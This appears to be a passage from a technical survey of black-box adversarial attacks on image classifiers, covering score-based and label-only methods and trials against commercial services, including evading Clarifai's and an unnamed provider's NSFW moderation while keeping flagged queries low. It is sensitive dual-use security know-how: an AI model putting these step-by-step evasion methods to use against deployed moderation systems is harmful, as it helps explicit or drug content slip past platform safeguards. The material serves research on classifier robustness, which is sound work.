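Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the ℓ∞ attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages cover only successful attacks. The figures for block flipping come from Moon and colleagues, who tested it on 10,000 images.

| Attack | Inception-v3: queries | Inception-v3: failures | ResNet-50: queries | ResNet-50: failures | VGG-16: queries | VGG-16: failures |
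|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 957 | 3.4% | 727 | 1.4% | 394 | 2.0% |
| Block flipping | 722 | 1.5% | – | – | – | – |
| SignHunter | 471 | 1.0% | 129 | 0.1% | 95 | 0.3% |
| Square Attack | 197 | 0.3% | 73 | 0.0% | 31 | 0.0% |

On VGG-16, the Square Attack's median was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Targeted attacks were much harder, averaging 4,584 queries against Inception-v3, though all succeeded within 100,000. For these attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with a measure that uses every class's score. The margin depends on the highest-scoring class other than the target, and because that class kept shifting, changes aimed at one class tended to cancel those aimed at another.

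The low untargeted query counts also depend on allowing fairly large perturbations, since a change of 0.05 in every pixel is visible. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced ε to 4 brightness levels out of 255, which made the changes imperceptible, the average rose to 1,013 queries on Inception-v3, 652 on ResNet-50 and 424 on VGG-16, with failure rates of 5.4%, 0.3% and 0.5% respectively.

The comparison also revealed a bug in the published bandit attack code, which selected test images without first standardising their pixel values as the networks required. Fixing it reduced the attack's ℓ2 failure rate on VGG-16 from 17.2% to 10.2%, so poor tuning was not the only reason for its weak result there.

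### The Square Attack on undefended networks in 2026

The Square Attack was still a strong test six years later. Fu and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, that the networks had classified correctly, with a limit of 2,500 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. They used no other attack in their main tests because the bandit attack and SignHunter had been too weak in early trials to give meaningful results.

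| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 100% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| RegNet-Y | 100% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| MaxViT-T | 100% | 15.1% | 84.9% |

These networks were undefended, and the same attack does much worse against classifiers that alter their scores. The attack failed on about nine times as many images with MaxViT-T as with WideResNet-50. Zheng and colleagues also found that two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and linked this to smoother decision boundaries. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, so a move away from convolution cannot alone explain the difference.

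Fu and colleagues also tested whether the strict acceptance rule weakens the attack by trapping it at a poor image. A version that sometimes accepts a higher margin left WideResNet-50 with an accuracy of 36.4%, compared with 1.6% under the strict rule. Another version, which accepts such steps often at first and less often later, left it with 58.1%. The other two networks showed the same pattern. On an undefended network with a limited number of queries, accepting bad steps therefore hurts the attack more than occasionally getting stuck does.

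## Attacks that see only the predicted label, from 2017

Gradient estimation and random search both need a score that changes when the image changes slightly. A label-only attacker has no such score, so the attack usually starts with a misclassified image and uses queries to bring it closer to the original.

### Why a label gives no sign of progress

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, explain the difficulty by replacing the scores in the usual attack formula with labels. If the predicted class counts as 1 and every other class as 0, the margin is 1 wherever the classifier is right and −1 wherever it is wrong. This is a step function, flat everywhere except at the boundary. Away from the boundary, ZOO and NES would measure a slope of zero in every direction, and the Square Attack would reject every candidate unless one happened to cross the boundary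 in a single jump.

An attacker can use extra queries to recover something like a score. Ilyas and colleagues did this in 2018 by querying the classifier on many noisy copies of the image for each estimate and counting how often it returned the target label. An attacker who starts from a misclassified image doesn't need these extra queries, because they can calculate the distance to the original without querying the classifier.

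### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack to work well on large image networks. It minimises the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation:

1. **Start in the wrong class.** For an untargeted attack, fill an image with random noise, and redraw it until its label differs from the original's. For a targeted attack, use any image that the classifier puts in the target class.
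2. **Step sideways.** Add a small random change, then adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before.
3. **Step inwards.** Move a small fraction of the remaining distance towards the original.
4. **Query.** Keep the new image if it stays in the wrong class. If the label reverts, go back to the previous image. Return to step 2.

Only the inward steps reduce the distance to the original image. The sideways steps move the image to places where the boundary lies nearer to the original, so the attacker can take more inward steps. Progress is slow because each step is small. If every inward step covers 1% of the remaining distance, the attacker needs 230 accepted inward steps to reduce the distance to a tenth. With steps of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 2,300.

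The attack adjusts both step lengths according to how often the image stays in the wrong class. To tune the sideways step, it queries some images after that step alone. If the boundary is nearly flat around the current image, about half of these images should stay in the wrong class. A much lower share means that the step is too long for the boundary to look flat, so the attack shortens the step. It lengthens the step if the share is close to half or higher. The attack lengthens the inward step when the classifier's label rarely reverts and shortens it when the label reverts often. The boundary usually looks flatter as the image approaches the original, so the inward step shrinks, and the attack ends when this step is close to zero.

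On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image on average to reach that point. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the image would look like only a tiger cat to people after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labeled it "Dalmatian".

The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. For ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues report a median squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel value, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Cheng, Le and colleagues think this comparison was unfair to the Carlini–Wagner attack because it used one fixed value of c, the weight on misclassification. When they tuned c for each image, that attack's perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 1.94 on ImageNet, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary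 Attack after about 261,000 queries.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step, although the rejection shows which side of the boundary the image landed on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. At the boundary, this is also the direction in which the margin changes fastest. Each round has three stages:

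1. **Find the boundary.** Use binary search on the line between the misclassified image and the original, stopping just inside the wrong class.
2. **Estimate the normal.** Query many slightly changed copies of this boundary image. Record +1 for each copy in the wrong class and −1 for each copy that gets the original label.
3. **Step away from the boundary.** Move along the estimated normal, further into the wrong class. In round t, first try a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t, and halve it until the image stays in the wrong class.

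The next round's binary search brings the image back to the boundary, usually at a point closer to the original.

Suppose the attacker queries x + δuᵢ for B random directions uᵢ of length 1, and φᵢ is the answer for direction i. The estimate is

n̂ = [1 / (B − 1)] Σ (φᵢ − φ̄) uᵢ,

where φ̄ is the average of the B answers. Subtracting φ̄ matters because the binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If 80 of 100 copies are in the wrong class, φ̄ is 0.6, so each +1 gets a weight of 0.4 and each −1 a weight of −1.6. The rarer answer counts for more. If all the answers are the same, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing, which is why the method works only near the boundary.

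Here is one round on the four-pixel classifier from the first section. Its margin is 2a − b + c − 1.5d, and the original image has every pixel at 0.5. The attacker starts from an image with a and b at 0.1 and c and d at 0.5, which the classifier gets wrong. Binary search finds the boundary where a and b are 0.25, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.35 from the original. From there, the attacker tries four directions, which for simplicity contain only 1 and −1.

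| Direction (a, b, c, d) | Effect on the margin | Answer | Answer × direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | falls | +1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | rises | −1 | −1, 1, 1, 1 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | falls | +1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | rises | −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Sum | | | −4, 0, 0, 2 |

The margin falls fastest along (−2, 1, −1, 1.5), so the estimate is right about a and d but contains no information about b and c. The first step, of length 0.35, lowers a to 0, the lowest value a pixel can have, and raises d to about 0.66. A binary search back towards the original then finds the boundary at a distance of 0.15. The shortest possible perturbation is 0.087, so one round has removed most of the excess.

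On real images, the attack uses 100√t samples in round t, or 100 in the first round, 200 in the fourth and 500 in the 25th. Later estimates need to be more accurate because there is less room for improvement. Under the ℓ2 norm, binary search to the precision that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright chose adds about 26 queries per round for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker with 1,000 queries can therefore complete about five rounds, and one with 5,000 about 16.

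Each trial change has length δ, the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. At a distance of 10, this changes each value in a photograph by less than a millionth on average. As with ZOO, rounding to 8-bit image files would erase these changes, so an attacker on a service that takes only such files would have to use larger ones and accept a less accurate estimate.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the attack steps in the direction of the signs of n̂, then clips each pixel value back towards the original. The table shows the median distance from the original for 100 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50.

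| Test | Boundary Attack: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | HopSkipJump: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ℓ2, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| ℓ∞, untargeted | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ℓ∞, targeted | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

HopSkipJump got closer to the original input with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000 in every test. Attacking without scores still took many more queries. After 1,000 queries, more than half of HopSkipJump's untargeted perturbations were above an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05, whereas the Square Attack, which uses scores, needed an average of 73 queries to succeed within that limit on ResNet-50.

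Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the ℓ2 procedure converges to a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, if it uses the true normal and suitable step sizes. This point may be closer to the original than neighbouring boundary points are, but not the closest overall. The main ideas were older than neural network attacks. *SurFree* (2021) notes that HopSkipJump closely resembles an earlier attack for removing watermarks from protected images, and that in 1997 watermarking researchers were already using binary search to reach the boundary and estimating gradients there.

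### Models without useful gradients

Label-only attacks don't use the model's scores, so they also work on models whose gradients are misleading or missing. Brendel and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's gradients almost vanish. A simple white-box gradient attack failed completely on the distilled MNIST network, but the Boundary Attack found perturbations nearly as small as those it found on the undistilled network.

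Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attacked a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no gradient. Its input was an MNIST digit with every pixel rounded to black or white. With the rounding threshold at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 after about 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000. Adversarial training resisted the attack much better, because it moves the decision boundary instead of hiding the gradient. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images at ε = 0.3 with 50,000 queries.

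### Searching over directions with OPT and Sign-OPT

Cheng, Le and colleagues turned the label-only problem into one that ordinary gradient estimation can solve. Their attack, OPT, searches for a direction instead of an image. For each direction θ, it measures how far the attacker must go from the original x₀ before the label changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label.

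The attacker wants the direction with the smallest g. Unlike the label, g usually changes smoothly when θ changes slightly, even for classifiers made of decision trees. The attacker can measure g by moving outwards until the label changes and then using binary search.

To improve θ, OPT measures g in 20 slightly different directions and combines the differences into a gradient estimate, much as NES does with scores. Each measurement needs a binary search, so one estimate can take hundreds of queries. On ImageNet, OPT reached an average ℓ2 norm of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000. In tests by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, OPT was ahead of the Boundary Attack after 5,000 queries but behind it after 20,000, with median untargeted ℓ2 distances of 13.91 and 5.26.

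Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, replaced most of these binary searches with single queries. The attacker already knows the distance g(θ) to the boundary in the current direction, so they change the direction slightly and query the image at the same distance. If the classifier gets it wrong, the boundary must be closer in the new direction and the change helps. Otherwise, the change counts as unhelpful. Each query shows whether g falls but not by how much.

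In the four-pixel example, an attacker who lowers only pixel a reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.125. Suppose they change the direction so that pixel d rises by a fifth of the amount that pixel a falls. At the same distance, the margin is now −0.03, so one query shows that this direction is better. A binary search would find the new distance, 0.111, but the attacker doesn't need it yet.

Sign-OPT tests 200 random changes u at a time and estimates the gradient as

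ĝ = Σ sign[g(θ + βuᵢ) − g(θ)] uᵢ,

where β is a small number. It moves θ in the opposite direction and only then measures the new distance with a search. The method is closely related to HopSkipJump, which also averages yes-or-no answers. Sign-OPT, however, takes all its samples at the same distance from the original, like the sideways steps of the Boundary Attack.

The next table gives average ℓ2 norms for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs, and the share of attacks that got within a norm of 3.0.

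| Attack | 4,000 queries: norm | Within 3.0 | 30,000 queries: norm | Within 3.0 | 160,000 queries: norm | Within 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 0% | 17.40 | 16.6% | 4.62 | 41.6% |
| OPT | 83.85 | 2% | 16.77 | 14% | 4.27 | 34% |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 8% | 2.99 | 50% | 1.21 | 90% |

Sign-OPT achieved more with 30,000 queries than the other two did with 160,000. These averages are not comparable with the medians for HopSkipJump, because a few difficult images can raise an average considerably. Cheng, Singh and colleagues compared Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump directly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that they needed similar numbers of queries, though Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a faster version of this search over directions.

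### RayS

RayS, a 2020 attack, also looks for the direction with the nearest boundary, but it considers only directions in which every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down. This suits the ℓ∞ norm, as in the Square Attack. The attacker has to find only the sign of each change, which does not require estimating a gradient.

As *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the search starts by raising every value, then flips ever smaller blocks of signs in the same order as SignHunter. It compares distances to the boundary instead of margins, and keeps a flip if it shortens the distance. One query at the current best distance is enough to rule out a flip that doesn't help, so only useful flips need a binary search to find the new distance.

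The table shows what this search does on the four-pixel classifier.

| Signs flipped | Signs tried (a, b, c, d) | Distance to the boundary | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +, +, +, + | none found | starting point |
| all | −, −, −, − | none found | undo |
| a and b | −, −, +, + | 0.167 | keep |
| c and d | −, −, −, − | none found | undo |
| a | +, −, +, + | none found | undo |
| b | −, +, +, + | 0.071 | keep |
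| c | −, +, −, + | 0.045 | keep |
| d | −, +, −, − | 0.100 | undo |

The search finds the best possible signs, and the resulting perturbation is less than half of the 0.1 budget in the original example. A photograph has far too many values for the attacker to flip individually. But testing every block down to the stage with 512 blocks takes only 1,023 flips, and each block at that stage contains 294 values.

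In untargeted tests on ImageNet with DenseNet-121 and ε = 0.03, Yuan and colleagues found that RayS succeeded on 47.9% of images within 500 queries and 93.4% within 5,000, compared with 10.3% and 19.2% for HopSkipJump. These results probably exaggerate the difference. When HopSkipJump's designers tested it on ResNet-50, its median ℓ∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so at least half of its perturbations were within 0.03. The two sets of tests used different networks and may also have used different starting images or settings.

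### Why targeted attacks cost more

Any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so targeted attacks cannot be easier. When the attacker sees only labels, they can be much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median targeted perturbation after 20,000 queries was larger than its median untargeted perturbation after 1,000.

The gap between targeted and untargeted distances depends partly on the number of classes. A single target class takes up only a small part of the region where the classifier is wrong, and that part usually shrinks as the number of classes grows. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attacked a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size. After 20,000 queries, the median targeted ℓ2 distance was 1.6 times the untargeted distance with ten classes and 4.8 times with 100. The factor was 13 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes,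 but the images were also larger and the network was different.

The starting image matters too. An untargeted attacker can mix the original with noise until the label changes, and the result still contains part of the original. A targeted attacker usually starts with an unrelated photograph of the target class, which is much further from the original. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a poorly chosen photograph can also leave the attack stuck at an image that is closer to the original than its neighbours are, but still far from it.

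Another problem with RayS is that it starts with signs unrelated to the target class, so most lines from the original image never reach that class's region. Yuan and colleagues measured this with 5,000 original images from each of three datasets. They compared each original with another image, set each sign by whether the other image was brighter or darker at that pixel value, and checked 200 distances along the resulting line.

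| Dataset | Classes | Lines from a non-target image that reached the target class | Lines from a target-class image that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.48% | 38.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.60% | 11.86% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.52% | 10.12% |

A target-class image was therefore about 19 times as likely to give a usable direction on ImageNet. It still failed to give one about nine times out of ten, because the signs show only which way each value differs, not by how much.

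### GuidedRay

GuidedRay uses target-class images to find a starting direction, then improves it with the RayS search. Yuan and colleagues found that trying many similar directions was wasteful, so the attack varies the target-class image before each attempt:

1. **Vary the image.** Add noise to the target-class image, rotate it, crop it or change its colours.
2. **Take the signs.** For each pixel value, record whether the altered image is above or below the original.
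3. **Test once.** Change every value of the original by the same amount in those directions and query the result. The amount is the root mean square difference between the two images.
4. **Continue or retry.** If the classifier returns the target class, find the boundary by binary search and start flipping blocks of signs. Otherwise, return to step 1.

A direction that fails in step 3 might have worked at another distance, but trying a new direction takes only one more query. The table compares targeted success rates on 1,000 images per dataset, with ε = 0.2 for ImageNet and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. The later Tangent and Bounce attacks use the shape of the boundary to shorten the search.

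| Attack | ImageNet: 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | CIFAR-10: 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| Tangent | 14.7% | 16.7% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 1.6% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Bounce | 12.8% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 29.0% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
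| RayS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |

GuidedRay also led on CIFAR-100, with 30.4% after 5,000 queries compared with 26.1% for Bounce. RayS had no target-class image, which put it at a disadvantage, but giving it one in a separate CIFAR-100 test helped only modestly. The comparison leaves out attacks that also use a substitute model. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) presents one such attack, designed for budgets as small as 100 queries.

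Targeted label-only attacks remain difficult. GuidedRay failed on most ImageNet images even at an ε of 0.2, four times the usual 0.05. That ε lets every pixel value change by up to 51 brightness levels out of 255. With 30 target-class images instead of one, its success rate after 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on only 5.7% of images, though none of the rivals tested exceeded 1.3%. Untargeted attacks gained little from the new starting method, and on ImageNet GuidedRay and RayS performed almost equally.

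Yuan and colleagues state that the single-query test accepted 47.2% of directions from target-class images on ImageNet, which does not fit the other reported figures. Checking 200 distances along such lines had found the target class in only 10.12% of cases. A 47.2% rate would also mean that two or three attempts were usually enough, but GuidedRay found a starting direction for only 42.0% of ImageNet images within 10,000 queries when it had one target-class image. For many pairs of images, then, varying the target-class image thousands of times still doesn't give a usable direction.

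### Latent geometric chords

An attacker can also search in the compressed code of an autoencoder instead of adjusting pixel values directly. A decoded image is usually slightly blurred, however, so it already differs from the original before the attack begins. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this by decoding two codes and adding only the difference to the original:

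x′ = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀).

Here G is the decoder, z₀ is the code of the original and z is the code that the attacker changes. The difference G(z) − G(z₀) is the "chord". If z equals z₀, the result is exactly the original image, even if the decoder is inaccurate.

Like HopSkipJump, the attack estimates the boundary's normal from yes-or-no answers, but it changes the code in random directions. It then searches along a semicircle whose diameter joins z₀ to the current boundary point. Every point on this semicircle is at least as close to z₀ as the current point, so the change to the code never grows. The semicircular search comes from CGBA, an earlier pixel-based attack. The table gives ℓ2 norms on ImageNet after 10,000 queries, averaged over 200 images or image pairs per network.

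| Network and test | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | CGBA | Latent chords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, targeted | 21.6 | 69.6 | 77.9 | 12.8 |
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 18.5 | 59.8 | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| VGG-16, targeted | 17.3 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 10.0 |
| Vision transformer, targeted | 10.7 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| DenseNet-121, untargeted | 3.7 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
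| VGG-16, untargeted | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Vision transformer, untargeted | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Khine and colleagues report that their attack's targeted perturbations on ResNet-50 are six times smaller than those of existing attacks. That factor comes from the comparison with CGBA, which did worst on this test. The perturbations were 1.7 times smaller than HopSkipJump's. The new attack's perturbations had the lowest norm in all four targeted tests, but not in the untargeted tests on VGG-16 and the vision transformer.

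The abstract also overstates how closely the altered images resemble the originals. It reports an LPIPS score below 0.01 after 5,000 queries. LPIPS measures the visual difference between two images by comparing a trained network's responses to them. On ImageNet and the Places365 scene dataset, the average scores after 5,000 queries were 0.010 to 0.019 for untargeted attacks and 0.058 to 0.144 for targeted ones. The score did fall below 0.01 in a face identification test. These scores are still much lower than HopSkipJump's.

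The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Khine and colleagues say that chords double the number of dimensions available to the attacker, from k to 2k. Their proof shows only that the number is at most 2k, so the gain could be much smaller.

The attack also needs more than labels. It uses an autoencoder trained in advance on ImageNet, though the same autoencoder worked on scenes and faces without retraining. In targeted attacks, the starting code sometimes decodes to an image outside the target class, and the attack then corrects the code with up to 50 gradient steps. Khine and colleagues do not say which model supplies those gradients. An attacker who sees only labels could not get them from the attacked classifier and would need a substitute model.

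## Tests on commercial services and the cost of a query, from 2017

Nearly all the attacks above ran on networks that the researchers held, where a query takes little computing time. Papernot and colleagues attacked remote classifiers in 2016, but the services had trained those on data the researchers uploaded. From 2017, researchers also ran direct trials against classifiers that companies had trained on their own data and sold as finished products.

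### Clarifai's moderation models

Bhagoji and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models for screening images. One detects "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, and the other sorts images into classes such as "drug" and "safe". Both returned a score for every class, so the researchers could estimate gradients as they had in their laboratory tests, by perturbing random groups of pixels. Against the NSFW model, the attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images, taking about 200 queries and roughly a minute per image.

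Their main example for the other model is a photograph of a syringe and a white drug, which Clarifai's model gave a score of 1.0 for "drug". After 197 queries, with no pixel value changed by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255, the model labelled it "safe" with a score of 0.67, although a person can still see what the picture shows.

If the 21 images had been chosen at random, the result would be consistent with any true success rate from about 76% to 99.9% (a 95% confidence interval). But the researchers picked the images themselves, so that range may not hold for ordinary uploads.

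Bhagoji and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to query the website they want to fool. Anyone can open an account with the provider, find an adversarial example there, and submit it to a website that uses the same model. This works only if the website uses the model unchanged and has no other checks.

### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Google's service was a harder target because it returned scores for only a few top classes. Ilyas and colleagues used the attack outlined at the start, which keeps the target class on that list throughout:

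1. **Start from the target class.** Take a picture of the target class and clip it so that no pixel value differs by more than 0.5 from the image to be misclassified.
2. **Raise the target's score.** Estimate the gradient of that score with NES and take a step. If the target class drops off the list, go back and try a smaller step.
3. **Tighten the limit.** Reduce the allowed difference by 0.001, clip the picture again and return to step 2. If even very small steps lose the target class, loosen the limit slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on.

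The attack ends when the picture is within the perturbation budget and the target class ranks first. Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds. At 50 queries per gradient estimate, those rounds take at least 22,500 queries, which helps explain why the laboratory version needed a median of almost 50,000.

For the test on Google, the researchers chose a photograph of skiers and the target "dog", with a budget of 0.1, twice their laboratory budget. The finished image still looked like the skiers, but Google's service gave "dog" the highest score, 91%. It also listed "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, so the attack would mislead a program that used only the first label but not one that looked for any sign of snow.

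Ilyas and colleagues published this one example without a query count or the number of failed attempts. It proves that such an attack was possible in 2017, but gives almost no evidence of how often one would work. Even if this was the only attempt, its success is consistent with a true success rate as low as 2.5%.

The first version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), calls this the first targeted attack on a commercially deployed system. The 2018 version claims only the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, and notes that an earlier transfer attack on Clarifai succeeded with 18% of its targeted examples. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports a later test on Google's service.

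### The price in money and time

Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 Clarifai's NSFW model was free for the first 2,500 predictions and then cost at least $2.40 per thousand. The table shows what four attack sizes would cost at that price and how long they would take at 200 queries a minute, the approximate speed of the Clarifai test.

| Queries | Comparable use | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
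| 2,500 | limit per image in the 2026 Square Attack tests | free | 13 minutes |
| 20,000 | longest HopSkipJump runs in the table above | $42 | 1.7 hours |
| 500,000 | slightly less than one full pixel-by-pixel gradient for Inception-v3 | $1,194 | 42 hours |
| 2.7 million | median for the 2018 label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues | $6,474 | 9 days |

At 200 queries per image, an efficient attack on 1,000 images would have cost about $474, or 47 cents per image. The less efficient attacks cost thousands of dollars per image. These figures use one provider's 2018 prices, so they indicate the scale of the cost rather than what an attacker would pay today.

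An attacker who instead queries a social network pays nothing per upload but has to keep within its posting limits. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day in 2023, so 20,000 queries from one account would have taken more than eight days, and 500,000 would have taken about seven months. These times assume the network does not suspend the account first.

### Flagged queries

A moderation system treats an innocent upload very differently from a forbidden one. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a plain query count misses this. They call a query "flagged" if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class, whatever the picture really shows. If every query costs c₀ and each flagged query costs a further c₁, an attack costs

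Q · c₀ + F · c₁,

where Q is the total number of queries and F is the number flagged. An ordinary upload costs almost nothing, but a flagged one can lead to a suspended account.

They measured both numbers for existing label-only attacks on a ResNet-50, treating each ImageNet photograph's original class as the forbidden one. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

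| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. HopSkipJump samples images around a point on the boundary, and if the boundary is nearly flat there, about half of those images fall on the forbidden side. RayS had a higher share of flagged queries, mainly because of its searches for the distance to the boundary, which made up 64% of its queries and were flagged 78% of the time. The other 36%, which checked new directions, were flagged 67% of the time.

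The total number of queries ranks these attacks in the right order but does not accurately reflect the gaps between them. The Boundary Attack makes fewer than half as many queries as OPT, but 77% as many flagged queries. If a flagged query is weighted as 1,000 ordinary ones, flagged queries make up more than 99% of the weighted total for every attack in the table.

Score-based attacks do even worse by this measure. They usually start from the forbidden image, so nearly every query is flagged until the attack succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that a security-critical system would return scores.

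### Fewer flagged queries at the price of more queries

Label-only attacks often need to find the boundary on a line between an image the classifier passes and one it flags. Binary search uses the fewest queries, but about half of them land on the flagged side. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that limiting flagged queries is the same problem as the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. With only one egg, the solution is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

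The attacker can also find the boundary by starting at the image that passes and moving towards the forbidden one in small steps until a query is flagged. A compromise is to take large steps first, then small steps within the interval that contains the boundary. The numbers below are for a line divided into 10,000 intervals.

| Search | Most queries needed | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 14 | about 7 on average |
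| Large steps, then small | 200 | at most 2 |
| Small steps only | 10,000 | at most 1 |

The best search method depends on the ratio of a flagged query's cost to an ordinary query's cost. Based on the largest query counts, the two-stage search beats binary search once that ratio exceeds about 37, and taking only small steps beats the two-stage search once it exceeds 9,800.

This change helps some attacks much more than others. OPT uses 98% of its queries to measure distances to the boundary, so it can apply the new search to almost all of them. About 93% of HopSkipJump's ℓ2 queries are single yes-or-no checks in random directions, and the attacker can't tell beforehand which of those will be flagged. OPT had been the worst attack in the table by the plain count, but with small steps only, its flagged queries on ImageNet fell from 4,975 to 686, fewer than HopSkipJump's 953.

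However, the new version of OPT makes roughly 1.7 million ordinary queries per image, about 350 times as many as the old one. At 2,400 posts a day, one account would need almost two years to attack a single image. An attacker who uses the new version instead of HopSkipJump sends more than 6,000 extra ordinary queries for each flagged query avoided. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore consider their ℓ2 attacks probably impractical.

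The result was much better for RayS, which needs to know only whether a new direction brings the boundary clearly closer. The search can therefore stop as soon as the distance has fallen by 10%, often before any query is flagged. With small steps and early stopping, RayS made 2.4 times fewer flagged queries on ImageNet but 3.4 times more ordinary ones. The two-stage search with early stopping reduced flagged queries by 44% and ordinary ones by 8%, so it was better whatever the relative costs of the two.

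### A commercial detector and the number of accounts

Debenedetti and colleagues then used 200 images to attack a commercial NSFW detector whose provider they did not name. Earlier label-only tests on commercial services had used three to five images because of the price. The detector rates each image from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as flagged. To avoid collecting new explicit material, they used ImageNet pictures that another classifier had marked as NSFW with high confidence.

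| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 |
| RayS with fewer flagged queries | 311 | 79 |

These are the numbers needed to reach a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255, four times the distance in the laboratory comparison. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures were still explicit. Debenedetti and colleagues think the detector was harder to evade because it accepted only 8-bit images. With these images, the ℓ∞ distance cannot change by less than one brightness level, so RayS cannot detect smaller improvements.

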